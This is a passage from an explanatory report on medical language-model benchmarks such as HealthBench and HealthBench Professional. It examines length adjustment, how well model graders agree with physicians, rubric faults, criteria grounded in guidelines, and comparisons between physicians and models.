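| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 33.1 | 95.5 |
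| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 36.6 | 95.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest unadjusted score and the lowest adjusted one. Its answers were on average more than 1,300 characters longer than any other model's in the table, and the adjustment lowered its score by 13 points. Astra's answers were less than half as long as GPT-5.1's. Anyone comparing the two models on unadjusted scores would conclude that OpenAI's models had become worse at answering health questions.

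After the adjustment, the scores have barely changed in a year. Astra leads GPT-5 by 0.6 points, about as much as chance could produce. The newer models may be no better at this kind of conversation. OpenAI prefers another explanation, that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models. At that ceiling, the remaining differences in score come mostly from flaws and randomness in the test, such as debatable criteria or grading errors.

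OpenAI has some evidence for this. On HealthBench Professional, its newer benchmark for clinicians' own queries, adjusted scores rose from 46.2 for GPT-5 to 64.7 for Astra. OpenAI also finds that gains on this benchmark predict gains on its unpublished health tests much better than gains on HealthBench do. But outsiders can't check those tests, and OpenAI doesn't estimate where the ceiling lies. The ceiling can't simply be the highest score a model can reach, since GPT-5.1 earned more points than Astra just by writing more.

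The length adjustment is rough because it subtracts the same amount for 500 characters of padding as for 500 characters on the warning signs of a stroke, and OpenAI calculated the rate from only its own models. But a benchmark that gives roughly three extra points for 500 more characters clearly needs some correction.

Scores also change with the grader. Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o mini by default, a smaller and cheaper grader. With it, GPT-4o scored 32% on the full benchmark, the same as at launch, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 22% instead of 16%. On a sample of 250 conversations, o3 scored 50.5% instead of 60%. The gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3 therefore shrank from 44 points to about 28. On HealthBench Hard, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5% instead of 2%. The samples and model settings were not identical, but chance alone is unlikely to explain changes this large.

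In December 2025, Inspect Evals used the same grader to score newer models from three companies, again on 250 conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 50.2%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 44.3% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 41.5%. Inspect Evals did not adjust these scores for length, so GPT-5.1's long answers may explain part of its lead.

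## Physicians and the model grader marking the same answers

HealthBench scores depend on the grader, so it matters whether GPT-4.1 marks answers the way a physician would. OpenAI released a set of physicians' verdicts that lets anyone check. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the set, which has 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, a model's answer and one criterion, which physicians marked as met or not met. In total, 186 of the 262 HealthBench physicians gave 60,896 verdicts. Most cases have verdicts from two physicians, and 77% of all verdicts are "met".

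The cases use only the 34 consensus criteria. The set therefore says nothing direct about the criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations.

### Measuring agreement with macro-F1

The obvious measure, the percentage of verdicts on which the grader and a physician agree, can be high even for a grader that doesn't read the answers. Most verdicts are "met", so a grader that marked everything as met would agree with physicians 77% of the time.

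HealthBench instead uses *macro-F1*, which Zheng and colleagues also adopt for their Chinese benchmark. It measures agreement on "met" and on "not met" separately, then averages the two. Suppose a physician and a model grader mark the same 100 cases:

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician: met | 64 | 13 | 77 |
| Physician: not met | 9 | 14 | 23 |
| Total | 73 | 27 | 100 |

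The F1 for "met" is twice the number of cases that both marked as met, divided by the physician's "met" verdicts plus the grader's, or 128/(77 + 73) = 0.85. The F1 for "not met" is 28/(23 + 27) = 0.56, and the average of the two, the macro-F1, is 0.71. The grader that marks everything as met gets 0.87 for "met" but zero for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43. The two graders match the physician's verdicts almost equally often, 78% and 77% of the time.

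GPT-4.1 scores 0.709 on the real data, close to the grader in the example. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, repeated the comparison on 3,000 randomly chosen verdicts before using GPT-4.1 to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, while physicians scored 0.681 against one another. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own analysis placed GPT-4.1 in the top half of physicians in six of the seven themes.

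GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does. Whether that is good enough depends on why physicians disagree with each other.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. If two physicians each randomly marked 77% of cases as met, they would disagree on about 35%, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a huge margin.

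Borgohain and Mariathas counted each "met" verdict as 1 and each "not met" as 0, then estimated how much of the variance is associated with the physician and how much with the criterion. Physicians account for only 2.4%, which means that few of them are generally strict or lenient. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounts for 15.8%, since answers meet some criteria more often than others. The remaining 81.8% is associated with neither.

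That last figure includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers, because the statistical model has no separate term for the answer. If one answer tells the user to call an ambulance and another doesn't, that difference adds to the remainder even when two physicians agree completely about both. The paper at times treats the whole remainder as disagreement, but a rough calculation from the split rate suggests that disagreement makes up about 70% of it and real differences between answers the rest.

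The researchers also found that the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, depending on the method. No two medical specialties differed significantly, and a numerical representation of the full text of a case predicted disagreement no better than chance. Dropping a few vague criteria or a few eccentric physicians wouldn't reduce disagreement much.

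### Missing information and medical uncertainty

One thing did make a clear difference. Physicians had separately labeled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, and Borgohain and Mariathas could match these labels to 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
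| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, but they disagreed no more often where medicine has no settled answer than on straightforward questions.

The paper doesn't establish why, but an invented example suggests a reason. A parent asks how much ibuprofen to give a feverish child and doesn't mention the child's weight. One physician may accept an answer that lists doses by weight, while another may think the model should have asked for the weight first. But if the parent asks about a treatment with conflicting studies, both physicians can agree that the answer should mention the conflict.

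Physicians disagreed most often on the context-seeking theme, at 30.0%, followed by emergency referrals, at 25.8%. Developers could reduce disagreement by adding the missing details to the conversations, but this would defeat the purpose of the context-seeking theme.

The effect is also smaller than it looks in the table, because the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. The comparison doesn't adjust for the criteria, so some of the gap may arise because physicians applied different criteria to conversations with missing information.

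### Two physicians, one attempt each

Exactly two physicians gave a verdict in 94.1% of cases. When the two disagree, we can't tell whether one of them holds an unusual view or the profession is evenly divided. A third verdict would at least show which side has the majority, and ten would show whether physicians disagree about the criterion or one of them misread the answer.

No physician marked the same case twice, so it is unclear how many disagreements reflect stable differences in opinion, such as how cautious an answer about chest pain should be. Some may have happened because a physician was tired or skimmed the last paragraph, and would have marked the case differently the next day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at the same borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. They think such inconsistency could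 account for 20% to 40% of the remaining disagreement in HealthBench, but this is a guess without repeat verdicts.

Having more physicians mark each case would average out careless errors but would not resolve real differences of opinion, so it matters which kind of disagreement is more common.

Model graders are easier to test for consistency than physicians, but they aren't perfectly consistent. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. When its main grader marked the same answers against the same criteria again, 7.3% of the verdicts changed, or almost one per answer, since each answer had 11 criteria. These changes should mostly cancel out over thousands of conversations, but they make the score of any single answer unreliable.

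### What agreement with physicians can prove

Disagreement between physicians limits a grader's score, because when two physicians split, the grader has to contradict one of them. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that this limit mainly explains GPT-4.1's macro-F1 of 0.709, but the limit is higher than that. If every case had two verdicts, a grader that matched the physicians whenever they agreed would have a macro-F1 between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it marked the splits. GPT-4.1 must therefore also contradict physicians in some cases where they agreed.

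Agnoli and colleagues found that the same calculation gives 0.68 for one physician against another. So matching physicians is a fairly low standard that leaves a grader plenty of room for improvement. Developers often set the standard there or lower. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), for instance, a model grader could pass by scoring no worse than the lower quartile of the physician reviewers.

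In a harder comparison by Hisada and colleagues, two physicians marked each of about 1,000 criteria, most of them specific to one conversation, and a group centered on the paper's physician authors then settled the disagreements. Against these final verdicts, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any of the nine model graders tested, which scored between 0.795 and 0.851. The physicians' scores are inflated, however, because their own marks went into the final verdicts. Against each other, the physicians scored only 0.756, which is lower than every model's score, but the models had the advantage of being compared with verdicts from which the group had removed many individual errors.

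In a smaller check, the same team compared graders with the original HealthBench physicians on 52 of the conversations. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 and the physicians 0.728. This result is less favorable to the graders than the one for GPT-4.1, but it is based on only 412 cases.

Two graders can also have similar macro-F1 scores but make opposite mistakes. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, compared five models on 6,853 of the HealthBench cases to find a grader for testing a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The table covers the cases where the physicians agreed with each other. The last column is calculated from Ren's figures.

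| Grader | Agreement when physicians marked "met" | Agreement when physicians marked "not met" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-253B | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.7% | 69.5% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.64 |

Llama-4 Maverick has one of the two highest macro-F1 scores, but it marked as met more than half of the criteria that physicians agreed were not met. An answer could therefore get points for advising a hospital visit when it had not done so. GPT-5 made the opposite mistake, marking as unmet three in ten of the criteria that physicians agreed were met. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, which is more balanced and whose overall rate of "met" verdicts came closest to the physicians'.

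A consistent bias like this is worse in a model grader than in a physician. The variance study implies that a physician's rate of "met" verdicts typically differs from the average by about seven percentage points, but with 186 physicians, the strict and lenient ones offset each other. GPT-5 marked criteria as met almost 19 points less often than the physicians did. If it is the only grader, no other grader offsets its strictness, and making the benchmark larger doesn't correct it.

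### Swapping the grader

The earlier results with GPT-4o mini showed that changing the grader can change scores and shrink the gap between models, but other swaps have made much less difference. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and o3 grade the same GPT-5 answers to HealthBench's health data tasks, some written with the researchers' guidance in the prompt and some without. The two graders' scores were nearly identical (for accuracy without the guidance, 0.644 from GPT-4.1 and 0.650 from o3), and both scored the answers written with guidance higher on every axis. Both graders come from OpenAI, however, so they may share grading tendencies.

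*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared graders from two companies on the same answers. The researchers had trained several versions of a model, using different models as judges during training. They graded the versions' answers to 3,931 English HealthBench conversations with GPT-4o mini, then again with GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The best version stayed first, though its score fell from 36.4% to 35.5%. The version trained with GPT-4o as its judge fell from 33.5% to 28.5%, dropping behind one it had led by more than two points. In general, versions trained with GPT judges lost the most, perhaps because they had learned what GPT models give credit for and so scored higher under a GPT grader.

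The nine graders that Hisada and colleagues tested differed even more in how high they scored answers. All nine were stricter than the physicians' final verdicts. The study's main grader, the fairly small open model Qwen3.8-27B, scored answers about 5 points out of 100 lower than the physicians on average, and OpenAI's much newer GPT-6.1-Sol scored them about 22 points lower. The same answers would therefore score about 17 points lower with GPT-6.1-Sol than with Qwen, a bigger difference than the gap between many of the models that people compare using HealthBench.

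A more capable model isn't necessarily a better grader. Of the nine graders, GPT-6.1-Sol agreed least with the physicians, and Qwen did better when it graded without reasoning first. Zheng and colleagues found something similar in Chinese: GPT-5.1 averaged 0.759 against two groups of physicians, compared with 0.777 for a small Qwen model and 0.826 for a grader they had trained for the job. One possible reason is that a stronger model applies the standard HealthBench grading instruction more literally than a busy physician does. Under that instruction, a criterion with several parts is marked as not met if any part is missing.

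Changing the grader affects most rankings less than it affects the scores, because a stricter grader tends to lower every model's score. Hisada and colleagues compared their main grader with Gemini 3.8 Flash on answers from nine models. The two gave the same verdict 86% of the time and agreed on how much the Japanese adaptation had raised the average score. A score can be interpreted only if the grader is named. Rankings are less reliable when scores are close, so a lead of two or three points should hold up with a grader from another company before anyone relies on it.

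### Why the wording of a criterion matters to the grader

The choice of grader seems to matter less when the criteria are specific. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, gave three graders 490 pairs of answers to medical questions, one correct and one containing a plausible error. With the same general rubric for every question, the graders differed widely in how often they scored the correct answer higher. With detailed rubrics that listed the expected facts, their rates were much closer. Even a weak grader can check an answer for a dose stated in the rubric, but a criterion such as "factually accurate" requires the grader to supply the correct dose itself.

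This may be why model graders did worse in Rwanda. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) had five models and six clinicians rate answers to community health workers' questions from 1 to 5 on eleven broad dimensions. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, gave ratings equivalent to the clinicians' on only four. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on eight. The models gave nearly every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians saw problems in some. The setting also differs from HealthBench in many other ways, including the local knowledge it requires, so the rating scale can't fully explain the worse results.

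The Rwandan results also show why a second model is a poor substitute for physicians when checking a grader. The models agreed with one another more than the clinicians did among themselves, but agreement between models and clinicians was lowest. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), which includes HealthBench data, reports that clarifying rubrics made model graders agree more with each other but not with people.

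### Whether it was the right criterion

The physicians marked whether each answer met the criterion they were given, so their verdicts can't show whether that criterion should have carried the points it did.

One conversation in the Japanese study, about chest pain, was originally set in Brazil. A criterion worth nine points required the answer to give the emergency number. The direct translation kept the Brazilian numbers, and none of 54 answers from 18 models met the criterion. When physicians changed the number to Japan's 119, the criterion was met by 48 of the same answers. The grader could have been right every time, since the answers didn't contain the Brazilian numbers. A Japanese physician applying the translated criterion would also have had to mark it as unmet, even while thinking the advice was exactly what the patient needed.

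Agreement between the grader and physicians also can't make up for a gap in the rubric, such as the missing penalty for ten aspirin tablets in the first chest-pain example. Farrow and colleagues show an answer with a hundredfold dosing error that scores the same as the safe original, and it would still do so even if the grader agreed perfectly with every physician.

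## HealthBench Professional: testing the criteria themselves

In April 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for health professionals in the United States, and HealthBench Professional, its benchmark for clinicians' own queries. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, the benchmark covers three uses: consultations about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote both the conversations and the rubrics. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the model under test writes the next reply in each of 525 conversations, each with one or more messages from the clinician. It also says that the final score adjusts for length.

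In about a third of the conversations, physicians were deliberately looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models. OpenAI also over-represented the conversations that were most difficult for its models, by a factor of 3.5. A score is therefore a poor measure of how often a model fails in everyday clinical use. The selection also puts OpenAI's models at a slight disadvantage in the company's comparisons with other companies' models and with physicians. OpenAI says its best system outperforms the physicians.

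HealthBench Professional has much shorter rubrics than HealthBench, with 1,135 criteria in total, or about two per conversation, compared with 11 for the median HealthBench conversation. With so few criteria, an answer has less chance to make up for a serious omission by collecting points for useful extras. But each criterion also matters much more. If a rubric has two criteria worth equal points, a badly written one determines half the score.

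### Eight ways a rubric can fail

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) checked the criteria for faults. They used a general list of the ways rubrics fail, which researchers mainly at the company Snorkel AI developed using ideas from educational testing. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe the current version, which has nine types, in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. Dixit and Hosseini used an earlier version with eight. The first four types in the table concern a single criterion, and the other four a whole rubric. The examples are invented.

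| Failure type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses a term of judgment without saying what would satisfy it | "Explains the risks well" |
| Bundled | Combines requirements that a grader could score separately | "Gives the dose, the duration and the main side effects" |
| Ungrounded | Requires a factual check without supplying the fact or a source | "States the correct dose" |
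| Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong thing, assumes something false, or is too narrow | Accepts only one of two equally good drugs |
| Missing criteria | Omits something checkable that the request implies | A rubric for a referral letter that never checks for the patient's allergies |
| Hackable | Rewards superficial features that don't improve the answer | A point for every reference cited |
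| Low-signal | Gives good and poor answers nearly the same score | Criteria so easy that every answer meets them |
| Redundant | Scores the same thing more than once | "Stops the drug" and "Says to discontinue the drug" |

Dixit and Hosseini had language models look for these faults. Their main judge was GPT-5.4, and they also report what a majority of five judges found:

| Failure type | GPT-5.4 alone | Majority of five judges |
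|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% of criteria | 55.9% |
| Subjective | 40.7% of criteria | 16.4% |
| Bundled | 29.6% of criteria | 11.3% |
| Ungrounded | 23.3% of criteria | 20.6% |
| Missing criteria | 97.7% of conversations | 89.1% |

These figures would mean that more than half of the physicians' criteria grade the wrong thing or grade it too narrowly, but no clinician checked the labels, and the judges disagreed widely. The share of rubrics they called hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%, and the share they called low-signal from 12.4% to 89.7%. They also disagreed about which criteria were faulty. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of judges averaged between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the type of fault. The same models were much more consistent when they applied the criteria to grade answers, with agreement of 0.74 to 0.88.

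Aich and colleagues tested this kind of judging on rubrics whose faults they knew. They took 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional and computing tasks, damaged copies of each in eight ways, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the damage or report that there was none. It was right 57% of the time. It labeled every misaligned rubric correctly, but it used that label so often that only a third of its "misaligned" verdicts were correct. It also labeled only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, though some of these may have had real faults. "Misaligned or rigid" is also the most common label for single criteria in the medical audit. If the five judges in that audit also overuse the label, taking a majority vote doesn't correct for it.

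The definition of this fault also suits medicine poorly, because it counts strict requirements that the user didn't ask for as faults. The relative in the first chest-pain example asked about an antacid, but the most important criterion was about an ambulance. Similarly, a clinician who asks for help wording a prescription may need to know that the dose is dangerous.

The high rate of missing criteria is easier to believe, since two criteria can hardly cover everything a clinical request implies. How much this matters is less clear, because a physician may have chosen the two points on which she expected models to fail and left out what nearly every answer gets right. But if a model makes a serious mistake on something she left out, its score doesn't drop.

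Bundling is the one fault that researchers can partly count without a judge, because the physicians often used the phrases "at least one of the following" and "all of the following". Dixit and Hosseini's figures imply that 372 criteria, about a third, contain one of these phrases, far more than the 11.3% that the majority of judges called bundled. The judges may have overlooked some bundles or treated a list of alternatives as a single requirement. The audit may therefore overstate misalignment and understate bundling.

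### Splitting the bundled criteria

Dixit and Hosseini also tested whether bundling changes scores. Suppose a criterion is worth 6 points and requires an answer to mention at least one of three warning signs. An answer that mentions one gets all 6 points. The researchers split such a criterion into three, each worth 2 points, so the same answer now gets 2. If the original criterion requires all three signs, splitting it raises the score of an answer that mentions two from 0 to 4. Both effects reverse if the criterion is a penalty.

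| Original criterion | Parts met | Points before splitting | Points after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 for at least one of three | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| +6 for all three | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| −6 for at least one of three | 1 | −6 | −2 |
| −6 for all three | 2 | 0 | −4 |

The same grader then marked the same answers with the original and the split criteria. Scores for the two kinds of bundle moved in opposite directions, as predicted. If the grader had simply become stricter the second time, both would have fallen.

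On HealthBench Professional, splitting the bundled criteria changed scores by a large amount in the conversations that contained them. Splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score by 8.4 points out of 100 when it graded its own answers, and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded the same answers. Splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points in the conversations that had them. Many conversations contain no bundle, so the average over the whole benchmark changed less. It fell by 3.1 to 6.0 points when the "at least one" criteria were split and rose by 2.7 points when the "all of" criteria were split. The losses came from cases like the first row of the table. Of 219 "at least one" criteria that the researchers could split automatically, 52 had exactly one part met.

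For a fairer comparison, the researchers had the same two graders mark answers from six models. Splitting every bundle lowered scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points under one grader and by 0.6 to 2.2 under the other, but did not change the order of the six models under either. In a smaller comparison with a seventh model, two models only 0.3 points apart changed places under one grader. So bundling matters little for choosing between models unless they are almost tied. It matters more when someone reads a score as the share of a good answer that a model delivers. Even then, it affects scores less than the choice of grader, which changed them by about 17 points in the Japanese study.

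The size and direction of the effect depend on the benchmark. LiveMedBench, a collection of 2,756 medical cases with 16,702 criteria, showed the same pattern, but all the changes were below one point. Its answers met exactly one part of an "at least one" criterion about 10% of the time, compared with 24% on HealthBench Professional. LiveMedBench doesn't mark bundles with standard phrases, so the researchers wrote a program to find and split them. Two models checked a sample of the splits, and one accepted 27% while the other accepted 73%. Splitting errors may have hidden part of the effect.

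On MentalHealthBench, which tests conversations about mental health, splitting every bundle raised most models' scores, by up to 1.8 points. Penalties make up 53% of the "at least one" criteria there, compared with 11% on HealthBench Professional. Splitting such a penalty reduces what an answer loses for a single mistake. The ranking of the four models again stayed the same.

None of this shows that the split scores are better. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that a bundle may be what the physician intended. Suppose a doctor asks which antibiotic to prescribe, and one criterion gives credit for any of three equally suitable drugs. An answer that recommends one of them is complete. If the criterion were split into one per drug, that answer would get a third of the points, while an answer that listed all three without choosing would get full marks.

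A physician may also have a reason to require every part of a criterion. For example, telling a patient to stop one drug without starting its replacement could be worse than giving no advice. Such a criterion uses *conjunctive scoring*, which gives credit only when an answer meets every requirement. Splitting it would remove a safeguard against rewarding incomplete advice.

Dixit and Hosseini still advise benchmark authors to write bundled requirements as separate criteria. This makes sense for a list of independent facts, but not for alternatives or for steps that depend on each other. Clinicians would have to decide which kind each bundle is, and the researchers leave this to future work. They tested only bundling, so the audit doesn't show whether the other seven faults change scores.

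The ninth type of fault, which Aich and colleagues added to the list, is weighting that doesn't match importance. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks, criteria worth more points tended to be less essential. GPT-5.5, in the role of various specialists, judged what was essential, so this result is a reason to check the weights in medical rubrics rather than evidence that they are wrong.

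### Expert opinion and guidelines

A criterion can be clear, specific and medically wrong. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) object that HealthBench relies on expert opinion instead of stronger clinical evidence. They think this could make regional habits and individual doctors' preferences the standard for a good answer. They consider the problem worse for poorer countries, where local guidelines may differ from the criteria, and note that HealthBench has little on neglected tropical diseases.

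They propose linking each rubric to *clinical practice guidelines*, the recommendations that professional societies and health authorities publish, and recording which version each criterion came from. Criteria with stronger evidence would carry more weight, though a patient's circumstances could override a guideline. This is only a proposal, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the Kenyan authors ran no evaluation. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a benchmark with rubrics generated from guidelines, makes a similar criticism of HealthBench and adds that HealthBench's physicians gave no transparent reason for weighting one item above another.

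Physicians' verdicts alone aren't enough to tell whether such criticism is justified. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, illustrate this with 5,105 cases from HealthBench in which GPT-4.1 and two physicians judged whether an answer was factually accurate. All three gave the same verdict in 3,380 cases, or 66%. If they were right in all of these and GPT-4.1 was wrong in the rest, GPT-4.1 would be 66% accurate and the physicians about 88%. But the same verdicts are compatible with GPT-4.1 being right every time and the physicians about 79% of the time. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires comparing the answers with evidence from outside the group of graders.

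Kaul and Khurshid compared the criteria of HealthBench Professional with guidelines and similar authoritative documents. They used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to search the documents for a passage supporting each criterion, and checked its work by hand.

| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline says nothing about it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
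| The guideline says that evidence or consensus is lacking | 9 |
| Not a clinical claim (such as formatting or asking for context) | 150 |

Of the 985 clinical criteria, 89% had support. Kaul and Khurshid claim 86% after allowing for errors. This is fairly strong evidence that the criteria in this benchmark are not mostly individual doctors' preferences. Only 28 criteria, or about 3%, contradicted the guideline, and in some of these the physician may have known about newer research.

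The count only partly answers the objection, which was about HealthBench, with its many questions from around the world. A criterion can also follow an American guideline and still be wrong for a clinic in Kenya. And support for each criterion doesn't show that the physician chose the most important ones or weighted them sensibly. For example, a rubric could contain only well-supported statements about diet and omit the drug that is making the patient ill.

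Kaul and Khurshid doubt that the high figure is good news. They cite large studies in which doctors' care followed guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time, and suspect that physicians who write criteria defer to documents instead of using everything they have learned from patients. But a doctor may agree with a guideline and still not follow it because she is short of time or the patient can't afford the treatment. The gap between the two percentages therefore doesn't by itself show that the criteria left out clinical experience.

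Their example of what a guideline can miss is more convincing. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen legs, low potassium and trouble taking all her pills. The swelling was a side effect of a heart drug, diltiazem, and the furosemide she took to reduce it was making her low potassium worse. Her physician recognized this, replaced the diltiazem and lowered the dose of furosemide, and she improved. When the researchers gave the case to OpenEvidence, it described its plan as based on guidelines and recommended more furosemide. A rubric built only from heart failure guidelines might have given points for that recommendation. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it shows why a physician still has to decide whether a guideline fits the patient.

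### Tracing each criterion to its source

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* describes Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark that puts into practice much of what Mutisya and colleagues proposed. It links every criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a particular version of a guideline, consensus statement or textbook. If a professional society changes a threshold, the developers can look up which criteria depend on it, though they haven't yet tested this with a real revision.

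The benchmark has 6,411 criteria across 1,536 items of three kinds:

- 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines
- 852 short scenarios that state the clinical question and give all the necessary information
- 365 laboratory reports from real patients, without a stated problem

Fourteen clinicians worked on the benchmark. Specialists wrote criteria that each describe one behavior, which should prevent the bundling that Dixit and Hosseini studied. A language-model system then compared each criterion with about 40,000 documents and reported whether the source supported the criterion, provided too little evidence, or didn't apply to the patient. For instance, a guideline for adults may not support a criterion about a child. The physicians, who decided what to include, revised the criteria and repeated the check until each one had a source that applied.

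The scoring also differs from HealthBench's. An answer that makes any of the safety-critical errors listed for an item gets no points for that item, however good the rest is. This rule covers only errors that someone foresaw and listed. Answer B in the first chest-pain example would drop from 0.10 to zero if the rubric listed its advice to wait as a safety-critical error.

All ten models tested answered at least 311 of the 319 guideline questions correctly. They earned between 29% and 66% of the available points on the scenarios, and between 18% and 45% on the laboratory reports. The lower scores are another sign that a model can answer questions about guidelines correctly without applying them well to a patient. But the drop doesn't measure difficulty alone, because the three parts also differ in format and in what their criteria require.

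Some of the lowest scores on the laboratory reports also depend on the decision to award points for citing sources. Nearly a quarter of the criteria for the reports are for "evidence matching", which requires the answer to state the relevant rule and name a source for it. The instructions were to interpret the report, with no request for sources, so a model could reach the right conclusion about the patient and still lose these points. On average, the models earned 17% of the points for evidence matching and 37% of those for applying the evidence.

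The developers defend the requirement by saying that a citation lets a clinician check the advice. That is reasonable, but under the definitions in Dixit and Hosseini's audit, a judge could call such a criterion misaligned or rigid. Linking criteria to guidelines also shows regional differences but does not remove them. The sources were mostly Chinese, so an answer based on an equivalent international guideline might get no credit.

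The model grader agreed well with physicians on this benchmark. On answers to 159 of the laboratory reports, its macro-F1 against the majority of three physicians was 0.93, while individual physicians averaged 0.90 against their colleagues. GPT-4.1, as the grader on HealthBench, scored 0.71. The two tests used different reference verdicts, but the higher score fits the earlier finding that graders do better with specific criteria. For both the grader and the physicians, agreement was lowest on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient.

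Longer answers still score higher, even with precise sourcing. When the researchers prompted two models to write more or less, each 1,000 extra characters went with about 5.8 more points out of 100. This is close to the rate OpenAI found on HealthBench, though a Chinese character usually carries more meaning than an English letter. The developers didn't have physicians answer the questions, so there is no human score for judging whether losing more than half the points on a laboratory report is poor or ordinary.

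## Doctors' own answers scored by doctors' criteria

A few benchmarks have a human score because their developers had physicians answer the same questions as the models. The physicians scored below the best models on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and the Chinese benchmark ClinConsensus. On the last two, they also earned less than half the points, even though the criteria came from other physicians.

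### OpenAI's two comparisons

For the original HealthBench in 2025, OpenAI had physicians write replies unaided and also edit its models' replies. The unaided replies scored lowest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Physicians could improve replies from the September 2024 models, but by April 2025, unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring physicians.

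The two models matched or beat the physicians on all five axes, including accuracy. The physicians didn't necessarily make more mistakes, since an answer can also lose accuracy points for leaving out a correct fact. As the benchmark's grader, GPT-4.1 marked its own replies as well as the physicians'. OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot.

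HealthBench Professional gave physicians better conditions, with unlimited time and access to the internet. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the results that OpenAI published in April 2026:

| Who wrote the answers | Score | Difference from physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 | +4.4 |
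| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

OpenAI's claim to have beaten doctors by 15 points depends on ChatGPT for Clinicians, which can search the medical literature. GPT-5.4 alone led the physicians by 4.4 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with them. With only 525 conversations, the 4.4-point lead may be partly due to chance. The Decoder points out that OpenAI tested its own models on its own benchmark, and that it is unclear how much of ChatGPT for Clinicians' advantage comes from the benchmark's design.

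But the lead has grown since then. OpenAI reports a score of 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra, 21 points above the physicians. That gap is too large to be due to chance, and the benchmark's final score already adjusts for answer length.

### Thirty criteria and a threshold of ten

In ClinConsensus, physicians' answers determine how many criteria a model has to meet before it gets any credit. Zheng and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba had 141 physicians write and check 2,500 cases from 36 specialties. The physicians invented some cases and adapted others from real patients. About 60% of the cases address a health professional, and the rest address patients, relatives or other lay people.

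Every case has exactly 30 yes-or-no criteria, a number the researchers chose after a pilot in which most cases needed between 28 and 32. All criteria count equally and none has negative points, so an answer about chest pain loses as much for omitting a lifestyle tip as for failing to mention an ambulance. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria don't reflect how serious an error is, and leave weights and penalties for future work.

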